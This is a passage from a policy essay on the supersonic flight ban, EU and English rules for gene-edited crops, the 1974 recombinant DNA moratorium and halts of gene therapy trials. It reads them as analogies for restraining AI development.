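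Fuel burn and high-altitude emissions are harder for the FAA to dismiss. A noise limit won't address the harm if supersonic airliners burn more fuel per passenger than the aircraft they replace, or if their exhaust does more damage at cruising altitude. The FAA did no environmental assessment of the proposal, saying it anticipates no environmental impacts. This is narrowly defensible because the rule certifies no aircraft, but the FAA lists opening the way to a new industry and much shorter journeys among the rule's benefits, so it can't consistently leave out the exhaust from those flights. In *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), Beveridge & Diamond reports that environmental and noise groups are preparing to oppose the rule, and expects courts to scrutinize closely whatever the FAA failed to consider.

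### A quieter aircraft that has not arrived

Based on a small number of research flights, a supersonic flight could do much less harm to people on the ground than the flights that provoked the ban. But no airline has tried Mach cutoff on scheduled flights, and the improvement is only in noise. The risk of a crash is a separate question, and an airliner that has never carried passengers has no accident record to compare with Concorde's.

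The rules have improved more clearly than the aircraft, because the proposed limit targets noise instead of speed. Regulators can enforce it by measuring noise directly, which makes it an attractive model for AI rules if an equally measurable harm can be found. The limit is still only a proposal, and the FAA calls it interim.

The return has been gradual. Two manufacturers are developing supersonic passenger aircraft. The FAA forecasts that no operators will seek permission in the first two years after the rule and that five will in the third, and it is uncertain when an airliner will be available to the public. Lifting the ban would not release a stock of finished aircraft, because nobody built airliners they were not allowed to use.

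Some of the conditions for an overhang existed. The ban covered only civil aircraft, so armed forces kept paying for faster engines and better materials. Greenberg Traurig puts American defense spending on hypersonic and other high-speed testing and infrastructure at more than $8 billion in fiscal year 2026, and expects much of this research to help civil aircraft directly or indirectly. The land speed record jumped in similar circumstances, but a drag racer could put a surplus jet engine in a car within months, while an airliner takes years to design, test and certify, and then needs an airline willing to buy it.

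It is less clear how much the ban contributed to the quieter technology. It gave engineers a reason to work on booms, since regulators would not allow a loud supersonic aircraft over land. But the incentive was weak, because even a quiet aircraft would have broken the speed limit, and companies had no assurance that the FAA would change it. Mach cutoff also depends on accurate weather data, fast computers and precise flight controls, all of which would have improved without the ban. In 1973 the FAA foresaw supersonic flights whose booms would not reach the ground, and in 1975 the International Civil Aviation Organization published guidance on how to fly so that booms stay away from people.

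A noise limit would have rewarded quiet designs from the start, but in 1973 the FAA did not know where to set one. The ban allowed test flights and did not apply to government research aircraft, so NASA could have studied how much noise people would tolerate long before it built the X-59. But there was little pressure to fund this research because there was almost no civil market for supersonic aircraft over land.

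## Gene-edited crops in Europe

Since 2018, the European Union has regulated gene-edited crops as genetically modified organisms (GMOs). It never banned them, but hardly anyone has tried to sell one under those rules. A new regulation, in force since July 2026, will exempt many edited plants from the GMO rules in July 2028. People still disagree about whether edited crops do any extra harm, whereas a sonic boom is a known harm that regulators can measure.

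### Editing genes and inserting them

A transgenic crop carries a gene from a species it could not have bred with. Spanish farmers, for example, grow a maize called MON 810, which uses a bacterial gene to make a protein that kills caterpillars.

Gene editing usually changes DNA that the plant already has. With CRISPR, the most common tool, scientists put an enzyme and a guide molecule into a plant cell. The guide matches about 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, in the target gene, and the enzyme cuts the DNA there. When the cell repairs the cut, it often drops or adds a few nucleotides, which is usually enough to disable the gene. This process is called targeted mutagenesis. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* groups it with cisgenesis, in which scientists add DNA from a plant that could cross with the crop.

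Breeders have also caused mutations for most of a century by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals. These damage DNA in random places, so breeders grow thousands of plants and keep the few useful ones. Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, gives the example of Golden Promise, a malting barley.

### The 2001 law and the 2018 ruling

The EU's main GMO law, Directive 2001/18, covers organisms whose DNA people have altered in ways that don't happen through natural mating or recombination. Mutated plants fit that description, but the directive exempted mutagenesis, which in 2001 meant mutating plants with radiation or chemicals, because breeders had done this safely for decades.

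A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups argued that the exemption should not extend to newer methods. On July 25, 2018, the EU's Court of Justice agreed. It limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record, reasoning that newer ones might carry risks like those of transgenic plants. A breeder could therefore irradiate seeds and sell the result without a GMO safety assessment, but needed full approval to sell a plant with one of the same changes made using CRISPR.

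This was a restraint on use. Laboratories could go on editing plants, but they needed a GMO permit to grow them outdoors.

### The test for category 1

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), numbered 2026/1388, divides edited plants into two categories. A plant belongs to category 1, and escapes the GMO rules, if it meets all of these conditions:

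- Each insertion or substitution made by targeted mutagenesis is at most 20 nucleotides long. Deletions can be any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three of these changes. Changes in regulatory DNA, or in the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein, don't count toward the three.
- Any longer stretch of added DNA is continuous and comes from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. It may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting combination already exists in those plants. The same condition applies to stretches of the plant's own DNA that scientists move or turn around.
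- The plant has at most 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning one basic set of chromosomes.
- The changes are not meant to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.
- No foreign DNA that scientists used along the way remains in the plant.

The limit of 20 genetic changes rises with the number of chromosome sets. Bread wheat has six sets and barley has two, so wheat is allowed three times as many changes.

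All other edited plants fall into category 2 and stay under the GMO rules, though regulators can ask for less data where the risk looks smaller. These plants still need a risk assessment, an authorization and GMO labels, and national governments can ban their cultivation. Useful traits such as higher yield or disease resistance qualify a plant for a faster review, but herbicide tolerance does not.

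A developer who wants to run a field trial in Europe applies to one national authority to get the plant into category 1. The authority has 30 working days to check the plant against the list. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and if nobody does, the authority decides within 10 working days. The process takes about 11 weeks, or about 18 if someone objects and the Commission has to decide. A company that wants to sell a plant without European trials applies instead to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose check takes about 12 weeks. None of these checks includes a risk assessment, because officials only compare the plant's DNA and intended traits with the list.

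Bags of category 1 seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, but food made from the plants needs no label. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, though an unavoidable trace in their harvest doesn't break the rules.

A dispute over patents nearly stopped the law from passing. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to ban patents on edited plants, because small breeders feared that large companies would own basic traits. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), negotiators later replaced the ban with disclosure, and a last attempt to restore most of it failed in 2026. Developers must now list the patents they know of in a public database, though nobody verifies the entries, and may promise to license them on fair terms. The Commission will study the effect of patents a year after the first products reach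 the market and can then propose binding rules.

The Commission must also draw up a program by July 2028 to monitor the regulation's effects on health, the environment and farming. Its first report is due three to seven years after the first plant is cleared, and a full evaluation is due two or three years after that, so the evaluation can't appear before 2033.

### A wheat that makes less acrylamide

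Nigel Halford's group at Rothamsted Research, an institute north of London, has edited wheat to contain less asparagine. This amino acid turns into acrylamide, a probable carcinogen, when people bake or toast bread. The group aimed four guide RNAs at a gene used to make asparagine in the grain. Most of the resulting changes were deletions, up to 173 nucleotides long, and a few were single-nucleotide insertions or substitutions.

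The group's first field trial was also Europe's first of a CRISPR wheat. The edited grain had about half the usual asparagine, and yields did not fall. The researchers also grew wheat in which a chemical had damaged the same gene. That wheat also had less asparagine but yielded almost 25% less, probably because the chemical had caused thousands of other mutations. In the EU, a company could sell the chemical version as ordinary wheat, while the edited one would be regulated as a GMO.

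To sell the edited wheat under the old rules, a company would have to send EFSA a dossier on its DNA, composition, toxicity, possible allergens and effects on wildlife. National governments would then vote. They have usually deadlocked over GMOs and left the decision to the Commission. The process often takes years. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a company spent roughly $6 million to $15 million getting one transgenic maize through the world's main regulators. A company might never recover that money from a trait that makes toast slightly healthier but brings farmers no extra income.

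The company would also have to supply a laboratory method for detecting the wheat. But as the European Parliament and Council accept in the new law, no test can distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA. For small edits, the old law therefore required a method that applicants could not provide.

The table applies the new test to the same wheat.

| Condition for category 1 | Low-asparagine wheat |
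|---|---|
| Insertions and substitutions of up to 20 nucleotides | Passes, with single nucleotides |
| Deletions of any length | Passes, with up to 173 nucleotides |
| At most three changes in one coding sequence | Depends on the plant |
| At most 20 changes per chromosome set | Passes easily |
| No foreign DNA left | Passes once breeders have crossed out the gene for the cutting enzyme |
| No herbicide tolerance or insecticide | Passes |

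The third condition could treat two plants differently even though both have a broken gene and less asparagine. With four guides, one plant could end up with a tiny change at each of the four cuts, which is one more than the condition allows. Another could lose the whole stretch between the first and last cuts and pass, because it would have only one change.

A plant that passes could get category 1 status in about 11 weeks, and breeders could then cross the edited gene into other wheats without applying for that status again. They would still have to register each new variety like any other wheat, which usually takes two years of trials.

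### England's head start

England left the EU's system earlier. Its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts a plant from the GMO rules if every change made with biotechnology is stable and could have come from traditional breeding. The Act sets no limit on the number of changes. An expert committee judges each plant, and the government then confirms its status. Food from the plant needs a separate authorization. The Food Standards Agency advises on this and looks less closely at species that people have long eaten safely. The farm ministry's *Precision breeding register* (2025) dates the detailed rules from November 13, 2025. They cover only plants so far.

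England does not require labels on gene-edited food, and this has exposed its rules to legal challenge. In June 2026 a High Court judge held in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026) that the minister had acted irrationally because officials had wrongly told him he had no power to require such labels. The judge saw strong arguments for waiting, finding out what labels would cost, and perhaps moving in step with the EU. The government had gone ahead because it wanted to attract investors before the EU changed its own law. The judge thought this a logical reason for haste, but not enough to uphold a decision based on wrong legal advice.

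The judge left open what should happen to the rules. Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported that the court would take up that question in November. The campaign group behind GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra’s secret bid* says that the government decided to keep its policy on labels within weeks of the ruling. England's lead may be short in any case. Under a food trade deal with the EU, its system will stay until 2028 and then faces an uncertain future, according to Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*

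### Whether approvals came in a flood

Developers in England must notify the government before they grow an edited plant outdoors or sell one. Defra's *Precision breeding release notice (reference: PBR/26/010)* (2026), published on September 8, describes a field trial of rapeseed with larger seeds. If the reference numbers run in order, this was the tenth outdoor release notified that year.

Defra seems to number its marketing notices separately for each species. Its *Confirmation of precision bred status reference PBM/26/TRAE/001* (2026) approved the status of a Rothamsted wheat on June 8. *Confirmation of precision bred status reference PBM/26/SOLY/001* (2026) did the same in July for a plant from the John Innes Centre, another research institute, that is probably a tomato, judging by the code. In *Precision bred organism marketing notice reference PBM26FRAN008* (2026), the code suggests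 strawberry, and the number implies at least eight notices for that crop by late August. That makes at least ten plants that someone wants to sell, about one a month since the rules took effect, though the eight strawberries may be variations on a single project.

This is faster than before, but English fields had held so few edited trials that almost any number would be an increase. Countries that never restrained edited crops make a better comparison. Argentina wrote the first rules for them in 2015. Developers ask a committee whether a plant contains a new combination of genetic material, and if it doesn't, the GMO rules don't apply. By the early 2020s the committee had reviewed a few dozen plants, animals and microbes, or several a year. Agustina Whelan and colleagues (2020) found that local companies and public institutes had developed most of them, whereas multinationals had dominated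 the country's transgenic crops. Cheaper approval therefore seems to have affected who could take part more than the pace of development.

Since 2019, Japan has asked developers to notify the government of gene-edited foods. The first was a tomato with extra GABA, an amino acid that the tomato's makers promote for blood pressure, which went on sale in 2021. In the four years after that first notification, developers reported fewer than a dozen edited foods, several of them fish. American regulators have told the developers of dozens of edited plants that they need no permit, but few of those plants have reached shops. Calyxt, which began selling oil from an edited soybean in 2019, never made a profit and merged with a competitor in 2023.

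England's pace looks much like Argentina's, so there is little sign of a surge in England. The EU could see a bigger surge because it is opening later, to imports as well as European plants, and on a date known in advance. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) mentions low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize that are on sale or well advanced elsewhere. The ban on supersonic flight created no such overhang of finished products. Osborne Clarke expects companies to spend the coming years preparing to apply on the first day.

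A burst of applications is therefore quite likely in July 2028, but not a burst of planting. Foreign varieties have to suit European soils and weather, and seed companies need several seasons to multiply seed. The European Commission must also finish the detailed rules on what applicants have to submit, and it began collecting evidence for them only at the end of August 2026. A lawsuit could cause further delay. According to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, a coalition of breeders, farmers and food companies has asked the Court of Justice, whose 2018 ruling began the restraint on these crops, to review the regulation.

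### Better rules or only looser ones

Most scientific bodies that have examined the question find no added risk in plants like those of category 1. The committee that advises the British government concluded in 2021 that risk depends on a plant's characteristics, not on how it was made. Johnson lists the Royal Society and Europe's academies of science among those that agree. The campaigners in the English case criticized parts of the committee's advice but brought no expert evidence against its main conclusion.

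In late 2023 ANSES, France's food and environmental safety agency, found no good scientific justification for the EU test's limits on the size and number of genetic changes. It pointed out that a limit on the number of changes ignores what they do. Germany's nature conservation agency made similar objections. EFSA answered in 2024 that treating category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones was scientifically justified, and that the limits were never meant to measure levels of risk.

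The critics have a good case against the idea that such plants "could also occur naturally". Farmers grow about 500 trillion wheat plants a year. If wheat mutates about as fast as thale cress, the weed in which geneticists have best measured mutation rates, a given nucleotide changes to a specific other one in about one plant in 400 million. Any single change a scientist might choose would therefore arise naturally in about a million wheat plants a year. A chosen pair would arise together in one plant only once in three or four centuries, and a chosen set of 20 never would. Breeders can combine separate mutations by crossing, but that takes many years, and nobody has done it for most of the combinations that CRISPR makes easy.

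But rarity is not a measure of danger. The number 20 is a poor guide to risk because one change can make a plant poisonous, while 20 others can be harmless. Breeders also object to the number, since inserting 21 nucleotides may be no riskier than inserting 20, and Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation* warns that the limits could make category 1 too narrow. The regulation also applies the number inconsistently. If two category 1 plants with 20 changes per chromosome set are crossed, offspring that inherit all 40 changes stay in category 1 without a new check. A scientist who made the same 40 changes directly in one plant would have to go through category 2.

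England avoids arbitrary numbers by having experts judge each case, but this makes the outcome harder to predict and more dependent on who sits on the committee. A count is easy to check and hard to distort. The manipulation of earthquake data at Hamaoka shows why that is an advantage, even if the count measures the wrong thing.

Conventional breeding isn't perfectly safe, which weakens both sides' use of it as a standard. In 1970 American growers withdrew Lenape, a potato bred by ordinary crossing, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. An edited potato could have the same fault, and the category 1 check would not test for it. The EU's general food safety laws would still apply, and its law on novel foods would require a risk assessment if editing had significantly changed the food's composition. Anyone who thinks that isn't enough for edited plants has the same reason to worry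 about ordinary new varieties, which get no more scrutiny.

A performance standard for crops would limit harms such as toxins, allergens or spread as a weed, whatever the breeding method. Canada comes close, because it reviews plants with new traits even if breeders used only conventional methods. The EU's new test is based on the plant's final DNA, which is closer to the harm than the breeding tool used in the old test, but it still applies only to edited plants. The clearest example of the problem is herbicide tolerance, which the European Parliament and Council exclude from category 1 because it can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. They concede that this happens regardless of the breeding technique, yet farmers can plant herbicide-tolerant crops from older methods without a GMO permit.

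The new rule is looser than the old one. It is also better, because it no longer requires an impossible detection test or treats deleting one letter of DNA like inserting a bacterial gene.

### What the restraint produced

Nobody has shown that edited crops have harmed people's health or the environment, so there is no earlier rate of harm per hectare to compare later crops with. Editing has become more precise, and newer versions of CRISPR can swap one nucleotide for another without cutting both strands of DNA. But most of that progress came from medical and laboratory research, much of it American, and would have happened without the EU's rules.

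The restraint also produced very little evidence about safety. The best evidence would come from growing edited crops on farms and watching the results, but the GMO rules made that rare in Europe. EFSA and the British committee relied mainly on what biologists already knew about mutations. Few of the countries that allowed the crops early track them after release, so the lack of reported problems there is reassuring but weak evidence. Labels on European seed bags will help researchers locate edited crops, but without labels on food, they will struggle to link an illness to an edited ingredient.

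The years of argument did improve the law by adding a duty to disclose patents. The Commission's 2023 proposal already included seed labels and regular monitoring, but the disclosure duty came out of later negotiations, after the Parliament had voted to ban patents on these crops. England moved faster and requires no such disclosure. But lawmakers could have required disclosure in 2018 without keeping the crops out of fields.

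The 2018 ruling caused real losses, but they are hard to add up. In a survey for Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, roughly 40% of small and medium-sized breeding companies and a third of large ones said they had stopped or cut back their work on the new techniques after the ruling. An industry group has reason to stress such answers, and some of the research probably moved abroad instead of ending, which would have reduced the benefits to Europe more than to the world as a whole. The ruling may also have discouraged farmers elsewhere from planting edited crops for export to Europe.

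## Recombinant DNA and gene therapy

European law let laboratories keep editing crops but kept nearly all the results out of farmers' fields. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments, which makes their moratorium a closer parallel to an AI pause that would halt research as well as use. Gene therapy grew out of the same science. Regulators have stopped parts of it several times since 1999, when a volunteer died in a trial.

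### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Talbot describes the usual method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, and a similar enzyme cuts up DNA from another species. A fragment of that DNA joins the loop, and scientists put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the loop each time it divides.

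Worry about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His laboratory was also interested in growing the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how a new enzyme then made such experiments easy, and how scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Donald Fredrickson later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

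The academy's committee answered in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria an ability they lacked in nature, either to resist antibiotics or to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. For other animal DNA, the committee asked only for caution. It conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. The request had no legal force, but Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed it.

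About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide what should happen next. On the last morning they voted by a large majority to resume work with safeguards, ending a seven-month pause. They still agreed to defer the experiments that looked most dangerous, such as those with toxin genes. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume without such detailed restrictions.

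### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed matching containment to the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. The NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions.

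The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, with airlocks, sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive an escape. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 was a deliberately weakened version, and EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. The table gives some of the combinations that *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists for experiments that put a mixture of DNA fragments into *E. coli*.

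| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

In early 1977 no EK3 strain existed, so anyone working with mixed primate DNA needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories.

The EK2 strains were a new kind of safeguard, bacteria weakened so that very few could survive outside a laboratory. The first one the NIH certified was χ1776, which the geneticist Roy Curtiss had designed to need nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory and to die on contact with bile. The EK2 standard allowed no more than about one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,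 1973-1980*. A milliliter of dense culture holds roughly a billion *E. coli*, so a one-milliliter spill could leave about ten survivors. This was a performance standard, because it limited survival but let scientists choose how to weaken the bacteria.

The P levels mostly prescribed equipment. The NIH assigned them by where the DNA came from, so teams pursuing the same product could face very different rules. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a maximum-containment laboratory in England. Its rivals at Genentech, a new company, faced much lighter rules because they built the gene from chemicals, and they made human insulin in bacteria first.

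The NIH began to relax the guidelines in December 1978. By July 1981 it had exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, which about 80% of all studies used (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In 1982 it decided against making the remaining rules voluntary.

Recombinant DNA work spread very quickly. In 1974 several groups were planning experiments, and by 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones. The pause probably explains little of this growth. The technique was about two years old when the pause began, so there was no established growth rate to return to, and the NIH lifted the restrictions in steps over several years. Companies also had no stock of products waiting. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted in 1975 because the experiments were harder than they looked.

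### Whether the danger was real

Ordinary laboratory work with recombinant DNA almost certainly didn't need strict containment. Berg and Singer count millions of experiments in twenty years without a documented hazard to public health. Containment can't fully explain that record, because most of this work has had little or no special containment since 1981, and still nobody has traced an outbreak to it.

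Biologists also came to understand why. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA can't turn it into a pathogen. That year, biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that don't code for protein. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make them produce a working protein.

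Little of this evidence came from the seven months of the pause. Some predated it, including experiments that two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented at Asilomar. These suggested that K-12 seldom passes its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. The most direct test came after the pause. In 1979 NIH scientists reported putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory. They fed the live bacteria to mice and also injected mice with them, and the mice did not become infected. The 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer exactly this sort of experiment. Fredrickson makes the general point that only the barred experiments could show whether they were dangerous.

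The pause gave scientists time to write rules, and biological containment became a serious plan at Asilomar. But the harm per experiment was probably close to zero all along, so the technology could not have become much safer. Everyone observed the moratorium, so we can't compare the outcome with that of a country that didn't pause.

The fears were better founded for work on pathogens. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, produced a virus that killed normally resistant mice and even some vaccinated ones. The 1976 guidelines had barred recombinant work with the more dangerous human pathogens, and that restriction looks wise in hindsight.

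### Scientists as their own regulators

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Berg had chosen the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and their expertise was too narrow. When Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. With a few more specialists in infectious disease, the conference might have reached the Falmouth conclusion two years earlier.

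Scientists regulating their own recombinant DNA research erred toward strictness, not the leniency people might fear from self-regulation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided one test of what the public would have chosen. In 1976 the city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a panel of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, studied the question. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The result suggests that wider participation would have changed the rules only slightly, but it also shows that laypeople could judge them. The NIH added two non-scientists to its own committee in 1976 and more in 1978.

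A more lasting weakness was that the guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway. The NIH could enforce them on academics by withdrawing grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's permission, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding.

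### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a gene. Doctors usually deliver it in a vector, a virus that can enter cells but lacks genes it needs to multiply. The first approved trial for an inherited disease began in 1990.

Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled it, and he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that could not have cured him. On September 13, 1999, doctors put about 38 trillion particles of an adenovirus, a type that normally causes colds, into the artery that feeds his liver. His immune system reacted to the virus within hours. Inflammation spread through his body, his organs failed, and he died four days later. Another volunteer had only mild side effects from nearly the same dose, which showed how much people's reactions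 to the virus can differ.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that his ammonia level had exceeded the trial's own limit. The researchers had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers, and the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of similar vectors. In January 2000 the FDA halted every human trial at the university's gene therapy institute.

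The NIH then asked for the records of other researchers using adenoviruses. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 on time. The treatment did not cause all of these events, but much of the evidence about the vector's risks existed before the halt, and nobody had compiled it.

### Leukemia in children without immune systems

The next failure came in gene therapy for boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, or SCID-X1, who can't make certain immune cells and usually die as infants without treatment. From 1999, doctors in Paris, and later London, took blood stem cells from 20 boys, added the missing gene and returned the cells. Most of the boys gained a working immune system, but five developed leukemia within six years, and one of them died.

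The vector came from a mouse leukemia virus that inserts its DNA into the cell's chromosomes. Insertion is useful because every descendant of the stem cell inherits the new gene. But the ends of the viral DNA contain enhancers, which can also turn on nearby genes. In four of the five boys, the vector had landed near LMO2, a gene that can drive blood cells to multiply, and one cell with this insertion among millions was enough to start a cancer.

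France suspended its trial in 2002. In January 2003, after a second child there developed leukemia, the FDA halted 27 American trials that used similar vectors in blood stem cells. Its advisers soon recommended letting treatment resume for children who had no good alternative. Britain let the London trial continue case by case, and the one boy in that trial who developed leukemia was treated after the first French cases were known. The French doctors restarted in 2004 and stopped again in early 2005 after a third case of leukemia.

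Some doctors still used the old design after these warnings. In 2006 doctors in Germany began using a vector of the same general type to treat ten boys with Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another immune disorder. Seven of the boys developed leukemia.

### What the newer vectors changed

Self-inactivating vectors lose their viral enhancers when they insert themselves into a cell's DNA, and a weaker switch inside the vector controls the new gene. Many are now lentiviral vectors, built from HIV, which is less likely than the mouse virus to insert itself next to the start of a gene. The table compares published results up to 2025.

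| Disease | Vector | Patients | Blood cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCID-X1 | Original mouse virus | 20 | 5 |
| SCID-X1 | Self-inactivating mouse virus | 9 | 0 |
| Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome | Original mouse virus | 10 | 7 |
| Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome | Self-inactivating lentiviral | 27 | 0 |
| ADA-SCID, a related immune deficiency | Self-inactivating lentiviral | 62 | 0 |
| Cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease | Self-inactivating lentiviral with a strong viral switch | 67 | 10 |

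The absence of leukemia among the nine SCID-X1 patients is weak evidence by itself, because there would have been about a 7.5% chance of seeing no cases even at the old risk of one in four. The change for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome is far too large to be luck, although some of those patients have been followed for only a few years.

The last row shows how specific the improvement is. Skysona, the treatment for adrenoleukodystrophy, uses a vector without the enhancers at its ends, but its makers put a powerful switch from another mouse virus in the middle. In several of the cancers, the vector had inserted itself in MECOM, a gene that can also drive blood cells to multiply. In 2025 the FDA restricted the treatment to boys without a suitable transplant donor.

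For treatments that go directly into the body, developers largely replaced adenovirus with adeno-associated virus (AAV), which provokes a much weaker immediate reaction and mostly stays outside the chromosomes. In the first trial of Zolgensma, an AAV treatment for severe spinal muscular atrophy, all 15 infants were alive without permanent breathing support at 20 months, compared with 8% of untreated infants in earlier studies.

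High doses brought back a version of the old problem. Reaching muscles throughout the body can take more than 100 trillion AAV particles per kilogram. In 2018 James Wilson, who had headed the institute that treated Gelsinger, published a warning after monkeys and piglets fell severely ill at similar doses. Four boys later died after taking part in a trial for a muscle disease. Some participants in that trial received 300 trillion particles per kilogram, about 500 times Gelsinger's dose by body weight. In 2025 two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved AAV treatment.

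### Treatments for a single patient

Gene editing can avoid viruses. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated KJ Muldoon, a baby with a disorder that, like Gelsinger's, stops the liver from clearing ammonia. Scientists had designed an editor in about six months to correct one letter of his DNA. Mutter (2025), in *Personalisierte Gentherapie zur Rare Disease Behandlung*, describes the treatment as the first personalized genome editing for a rare inherited disease. Tiny fat particles carried the instructions for the editor into his liver, where they broke down within days. Patients usually can't have a second dose of a viral vector because they develop antibodies to it, but KJ received three doses. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine. His case alone is little evidence of how often the method would cause harm.

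Fat particles have risks too. In late 2025 the FDA halted two large trials of a CRISPR treatment from Intellia after a participant developed severe liver injury and later died. Another Intellia CRISPR treatment has succeeded in a late-stage trial against a rare swelling disorder, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*.

Ordinary drug rules fit these treatments badly because nobody can run a large trial of a drug made for one child. In early 2026 the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework, under which developers would show that the treatment corrects the known cause of a disease, that the edit took place, and that patients did better than the disease's usual course would predict. On October 27 the agency went further with a plan for therapies that serve different groups of patients with the same disease, according to Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*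 (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026), one application could cover many versions of a therapy that differ in the guide RNA, the part that finds the target. Beam Therapeutics, a gene-editing company, expects each new version to need about 10% of a full development program.

This is sensible for the risks that all versions share, such as a reaction to the fat particles, because each patient adds evidence about the risk to the next. It is less reassuring about edits in the wrong place, because every new guide could have its own unintended targets. Laboratory tests can find many of these targets, but laboratory tests also led doctors to underestimate the danger that caused the leukemias. Both plans were still drafts in November.

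### Whether the halts made gene therapy safer

The main fix existed before any trial stopped. Scientists had described self-inactivating vectors in 1986, 16 years before the first leukemia, and had made lentiviral versions by 1998. Doctors chose the older design because the danger seemed remote. Researchers learned how it caused cancer by studying the sick children's cells, and trials after the halts showed that the new vectors worked better. Laboratories had also begun to develop AAV in the 1980s, and the fat particles came largely from work on other drugs and on vaccines.

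A longer halt before 1999 would therefore probably have taught doctors little about either danger. The halts did spare some patients a known risk and pushed researchers to change vectors. But they also delayed treatment for children who might have died without it, so Britain's decision to continue was defensible even though one more boy developed leukemia.

The rules improved mainly in what they require researchers to monitor and report. The FDA now recommends following patients for up to 15 years if their treatment inserts itself into chromosomes, which is long enough to catch most cancers like these. The agency sets no fixed limit on the harm a vector may cause, but weighs the risk against the severity of the disease. Skysona can therefore stay on the market with a cancer rate that would be unacceptable in a treatment for a milder illness.

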